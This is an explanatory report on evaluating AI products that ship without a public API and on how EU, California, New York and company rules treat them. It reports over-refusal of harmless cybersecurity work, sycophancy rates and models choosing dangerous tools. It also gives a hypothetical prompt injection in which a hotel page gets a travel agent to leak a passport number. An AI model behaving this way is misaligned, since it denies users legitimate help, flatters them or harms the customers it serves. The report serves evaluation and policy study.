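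Outsiders can also design a test and let the company run it. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta staff ran PropensityBench, which the university's researchers had developed with Scale AI and others. It has 5,874 scenarios that tempt a model to use dangerous simulated tools, such as one for hacking a competitor. Meta's Muse Spark chose the dangerous tools less often than current leading models did. The researchers couldn't have run this test through Meta AI, which had no way to connect their tools. But Meta controlled the settings and the model, so the result is harder to believe than if the researchers had run the test themselves.

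### Hundreds of maths problems by hand

Outsiders can test a model without an API or special access if they have enough staff and patience. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which people could use only in the Gemini app. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how four employees typed in 350 problems over several days. They saved each answer and took a screenshot to show they had selected the right mode, and a colleague checked the screenshots. When the app gave no answer, they tried again up to ten times, but nine problems remained unanswered.

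Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 10% in the hardest, both records at the time. Epoch AI had to depart from its usual method, in which a program gives the model tools for running code and submitting answers. Instead, the staff asked for each answer as a short piece of code and corrected some formatting faults by hand. A strict automatic grader would have marked eight more answers wrong in the easier tiers, lowering the score there by about 3 points.

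Google commissioned the work, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. The published account gives no cost, but if "several days" meant four full working days for each employee, the test took 16 person-days. Repeating every problem 16 times, as OpenAI did with its hacking challenges, would then have taken 256. The single run produced five successes in about 50 attempts at the hardest problems, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 23%.

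A second set of manual tests allowed a direct comparison between an app and an API. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems in the web app. After OpenAI opened an API for the model, Epoch AI reran the problems with its usual scaffold. GPT-5 Pro again solved six, but only four were the same. The matching totals suggest that the manual method was sound. They are weak evidence that apps and APIs give equivalent results in general, because the sample was small and maths problems contain nothing for a product's filters to block.

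### When an API test misses the product

A tester with API access can wrongly assume that API results also describe the app. The best-known dispute over this concerned answers about elections. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, had election officials and other experts grade five models' answers to voters' questions. They judged about half inaccurate.

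The project had sent its questions through APIs, and a Meta spokesman called the findings meaningless because they didn't reflect what people experience in a chatbot. Google said it was working to make its API service more accurate. Anthropic said it would soon add a measure to give users accurate voting information.

Meta's objection was partly right. An app's answer to a voter depends on the app's search results and instructions as well as the model, and the study didn't measure those. But "meaningless" goes too far, because developers were building their own products on the same APIs. Meta could also have put the questions to its own chatbot and published the answers. The models are long out of date, so the study is useful now mainly for the argument about method.

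Meta's tests of Muse Spark are much newer evidence of how far an app can differ from the model inside it. Lower figures are better in this table.

| Measure | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI Instant | Meta AI Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cybersecurity questions refused | 11.0% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Harmless cybersecurity agent tasks refused | 4.3% | 34.7% | 27.2% |
| Sycophantic answers | 62.9% | – | 50.1% |

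Testing only the model would have badly underestimated how often Meta AI refused to help a student trying to understand a firewall, and overestimated how often it flattered people. The choice of mode may account for some of the gap in sycophancy, since more reasoning alone lowered the model's rate to 57.7%. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction would turn a model's scores into the product's.

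### Ways to let more people test

Companies already commonly give chosen evaluators early access, and some have published unflattering results from it. Meta, for example, disclosed Apollo's finding on launch day. But the developer chooses the testers and decides what they can see, and an evaluator that wants to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism. The public also can't see which testers a company turned down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers standardise third-party access, which would make it depend less on developers' goodwill.

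For a product-only release, a researcher API would probably help most, if it gave access to the product as well as the model. Approved researchers could send automated questions to Meta AI with its real system prompt and search tool, then repeat them without the product layer. They would also need a fixed version and a log of tool use. Meta already had an internal API for this kind of testing, so much of the engineering was done. The company would still have to vet applicants and pay for the computing, but at about 50 cents a report, even a few thousand runs would cost little compared with the staff time.

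Companies could help outside testers at little expense by offering them legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. This would help someone who wants to publish a jailbreak of Meta AI without losing a personal Facebook account. It wouldn't raise a quota or reveal a system prompt, so it would help more with finding individual faults than with measuring how often they occur. Companies worry, reasonably, that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register in advance would reduce that risk, but it would exclude people who find a problem by accident.

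Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors cannot test a model rigorously just by sending questions and reading answers, however many they send. With access to a model's internal workings, auditors can build stronger attacks, look for the causes of failures, and retrain the model to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. They could use documents about the training data and the developer's own tests to decide where to look. By this standard, an ordinary API is inadequate, and a chat window gives auditors even less access.

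Developers have good reasons to be careful with access this deep. A stolen copy of a model would run without the company's monitoring, and competitors could learn from its full reasoning. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through controlled systems or on the company's premises, under contracts that restrict what they may take away. That would reduce the risk of theft but limit the number of auditors, so it suits questions about weapons or sabotage better than routine checks. Auditors would also need the product itself. Even with complete access to Muse Spark's internals, they couldn't have learned how often Meta AI refused harmless questions, because much of that caution came from the software around the model.

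## What laws and company frameworks require

Until recently, AI companies largely decided for themselves what to test before a release and when to publish the results. The EU and California now regulate both to some extent, New York will follow in January 2027, and the largest companies have published frameworks for handling dangerous models. A company planning a product-only release needs to know whether each rule applies to the release, and whether testing only the product would satisfy it.

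An example makes the requirements easier to compare. A large developer trains a general language model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations and offers it only as a travel-booking agent. A customer might ask for a week in Lisbon for under €900, and the agent searches for flights, compares hotels and pays with a saved card. Its system prompt tells it to decline all other requests, and the developer offers no API. The model could still answer difficult questions about viruses or software flaws if somebody got past the prompt.

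### When the EU treats a product as a model release

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission says an AI agent is typically a system that contains such a model. If only the system rules applied, the travel company could concentrate on its app.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, prevents this. A company that releases a product containing its own model also places the model on the market, so both sets of rules apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples that fit most product-only releases, including a chatbot on a website and an app in an app store.

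The guidelines would cover the model even if the company used it only to rank hotels, without showing it to customers, because the ranking is essential to a service for other people. Purely internal uses, such as sorting the company's own memos, are exempt. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), models with "systemic risk" don't qualify for this exemption.

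The Act's testing duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and training the travel model took 30 times that many. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which could be before training ends.

### Whether a travel model is a general-purpose model

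The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Only the system prompt limits the company's model to travel, and without the prompt it could write code or explain a virus. The company would have a much better case that the model isn't general-purpose if training had left it unable to do much besides book trips. The European Commission accepts that a model trained to transcribe speech, even a large one, isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well.

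A company could also accept that its model is general-purpose but deny that it poses a systemic risk. The most obvious argument for this would fail, because the Commission won't exempt a model because of safeguards the company has added or plans to add, and an instruction to decline questions about viruses is clearly a safeguard.

It's less clear whether the lack of a command line counts as a safeguard. The Commission advises companies that contest the label to describe the model's "expected tool use", along with other things that may affect its capabilities. The travel company could argue that a model with only booking tools is less capable. The Commission could answer that the company chose those tools and can add others at any time, so their absence is another safeguard. The second reading seems better, because changing the tools doesn't change the model. The company could still count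 the limit on tools later, as part of reducing the risk.

The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission alone enforces these duties and will follow its own interpretation, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. Models on the market before August 2025, which probably include the one OpenAI launched in deep research, have until August 2027 to comply.

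### What the Code of Practice requires of testers

The Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk but leaves most of the detail to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, so the code is a reasonable guide to what the Commission expects of Meta too.

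The chapter covers models rather than systems, but signatories must consider the software that a model may become part of. Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. Their elicitation must also match the "expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent tools and scaffolding. The code's wording requires testers to meet both standards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) interprets it the same way.

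Under the standard on context, testers would give the travel company's model a flight search, a hotel search and a way to pay. The context also includes any product the company is considering, so if managers have discussed an API or a coding tool, the testers should try those as well. They must also look at how people use similar models, unless the company can rule out such uses of its own. A company that runs its model only in its own app may be able to do that if the app's limits hold, but Codex's limit on outside software lasted a day.

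The standard on misuse is harder to limit to the product. On a narrow reading, testers need to try only what a skilled person could do through the travel agent's chat box, because that is all someone misusing it has. A wider reading requires testers to match what that person could do with the model itself, including writing a scaffold for it.

The wider reading fits the rest of the European Commission's code better, at least for weapons and hacking. Signatories must guard against theft of the model, since a thief could use it outside the product's chat box. In their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, they must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Testing an AI travel agent that declines every question about viruses shows only the risk with safeguards in place. The code therefore calls for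 giving testers, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Releasing the model only inside a product still matters under the code, which lists tools, scale and release strategy among the sources of risk and gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. The travel company could cite the lack of an API as one reason the remaining risk is acceptable. It would then have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, such as opening an API.

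### Access for outside evaluators

Under the code, a company with no public API may still have to give outsiders access to its model. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API or on their own premises. Models about as safe as one the company has already assessed are exempt.

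This is much more than a subscriber gets. An evaluator could test whether the travel model can give instructions for making a toxin, then check whether customers could get them through the app. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as those on disclosing vulnerabilities. This promise is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the company publishes the selection criteria, and the code sets no minimum number of evaluators, so a company could try to satisfy this rule with a handful of them.

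### What counts as deployment in California

California regulates publication more than testing. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the travel model. If the travel model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would still presume it posed systemic risk, but California's law wouldn't apply.

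A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A customer who books a hotel through the agent seems to be using the model, so the product-only release would require a report.

The law lists use separately from modification, copying and combination, and the state exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The company's lawyers might object that the customer uses an app and that nobody outside the company has received the model. Modification, copying and combination do sound more like things a software developer would do than things a customer would do. But the lawyers' reading would also exempt every chatbot whose model had no API, which would defeat much of the purpose of a transparency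 law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions, so a California court would probably settle the question in a lawsuit brought by the attorney general. The legislature could also clarify the definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but "deploy" isn't one of them.

### What California requires a company to publish

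The transparency report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. If this law had covered deep research in February 2025, OpenAI could not have waited 23 days to publish its safety results. Meta's launch-day summary of Muse Spark may have been enough to comply, even though the full report came later.

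California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. A framework must describe how the company assesses whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Those words concern the model, so a framework that covered only the app would be hard to defend. But nothing in the law clearly forbids a framework under which the company tests the model only with the tools its customers will have. The attorney general would have an easier case against a company that broke its framework, or misled the public about it, than against one that wrote a weak framework and followed it.

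The law also leaves out the most likely accidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't require the company to test whether a malicious hotel page could get the travel agent to send a customer's passport number to a stranger.

### New York from January 2027

New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

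An earlier bill in the New York State Legislature also covered simply using a frontier model, which would have included the travel company under any interpretation because it runs the model itself. The removal of this provision gives the company a weak argument that running an app is not deployment, but legislators more likely removed it to make the two states' laws match.

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes the argument less useful. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. A company that serves the agent to New Yorkers arguably operates the model there, even if it has not deployed it. But the statement covers the company's owners and contact details, so it would reveal nothing about safety tests.

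| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety results due | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Highest penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
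| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can make regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could clarify what "deploy" means without a lawsuit, though a court could still disagree.

Neither the office nor the attorney general could enforce this law against a start-up that rents another company's model to build an AI travel agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. The companies behind two identical booking apps could therefore have different legal duties, depending on who trained the model. That makes sense for bioweapons risks, which the model's maker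 is best placed to test for, but it does little to protect the customer with the passport.

### How OpenAI rates a model sold for one purpose

Company frameworks used to be voluntary. California can now penalize large developers that don't follow theirs, so it matters more whether a framework describes the model or the product.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex under its Preparedness Framework by what the model could do. Although it intended the model for software work, it ran four biology tests and treated the model as High risk in biology and chemistry. As it had for deep research, OpenAI gave the model hacking tools for the capture-the-flag tests. Its report describes the product's protections, such as the sandbox, separately from the training that changed the model's behaviour.

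OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a refusal can hide an ability. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions in one biology test. The travel agent would decline all of them and so get a perfect score under this rule. To learn what the model can actually do, OpenAI would have to test it without its travel instructions.

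An OpenAI travel agent would therefore probably get the same danger rating as the model inside it. The booking-only design would matter next, when OpenAI decided whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's leadership and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, review the test results. Outsiders have no part in the rating unless OpenAI invites them or a regulator objects.

### Two versions of Meta's threshold

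Meta's July report describes the "high risk" threshold in the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework in two ways. Near the start of the report, a model reaches the threshold if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. In the chapter on chemical and biological risks, it reaches the threshold if "the deployment" could do so. The two descriptions will usually lead to the same rating, but they might not for a travel app that discusses only flights and hotels. The underlying model might be able to help someone make a pathogen even though the app couldn't.

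Meta makes this assessment before taking mitigations into account, even when the assessment refers to the deployment. The rating therefore depends on whether the booking-only design counts as a mitigation or as part of the deployment. If it's a mitigation, Meta has to ignore it at this stage, and the agent is rated high risk under both wordings. If it's part of the deployment, Meta could rate the agent moderate risk from the start and skip some of the work that a high rating brings.

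Meta's practice offers some support for each reading. It rated Muse Spark's hacking ability using tools that Meta AI users didn't have, which fits the reading that the rating applies to the model itself. But it put off part of its biology assessment in April because there was no public API, which fits the other reading. Meta could remove the ambiguity by choosing one wording. If it doesn't, and California's attorney general accuses the company of breaking its own framework, a court might have to decide which reading is right.

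The second stage is clearer. Meta releases a model only if the risk left after mitigations is "moderate or lower", and it judges that risk in the setting where people will use the model. A booking-only app would make that standard much easier to meet, provided the company had tested whether users could get past the app's limits.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in November 2025. Both companies signed the EU code, which requires them to define levels of systemic risk by a model's capabilities and lets them add other measures, such as risk estimates. If either company made the travel agent, it would need to know what the model could do outside the app. The app's limits could then lower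 the estimated likelihood of harm.

### If the travel company opens an API

The travel company might offer the same model to outside developers a year after launch. Under its guidelines, the European Commission would still treat it as the same model, and would expect the company to have kept assessing the risks since launch, with more thorough work before key decisions. Signatories to the code also run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. They needn't repeat work that is still appropriate. That might include tests of the bare model's knowledge of biology, but probably not jailbreak tests of the booking agent.

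California and New York require much less at this point. A developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it can offer a model through an API without changing it. The company could have published a report that listed booking travel as the intended use, then let developers build hacking agents on the model without publishing another.

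Removing the system prompt and adding tools probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, because both states' definitions of a frontier model describe modifications as things like fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are forms of training. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so a company could state there that offering a model through an API counts as one. Legislators could close the gap for all developers by requiring an updated report whenever a developer substantially expands access to a model or the tools it can use. New York's new office may be able to do the same by regulation.
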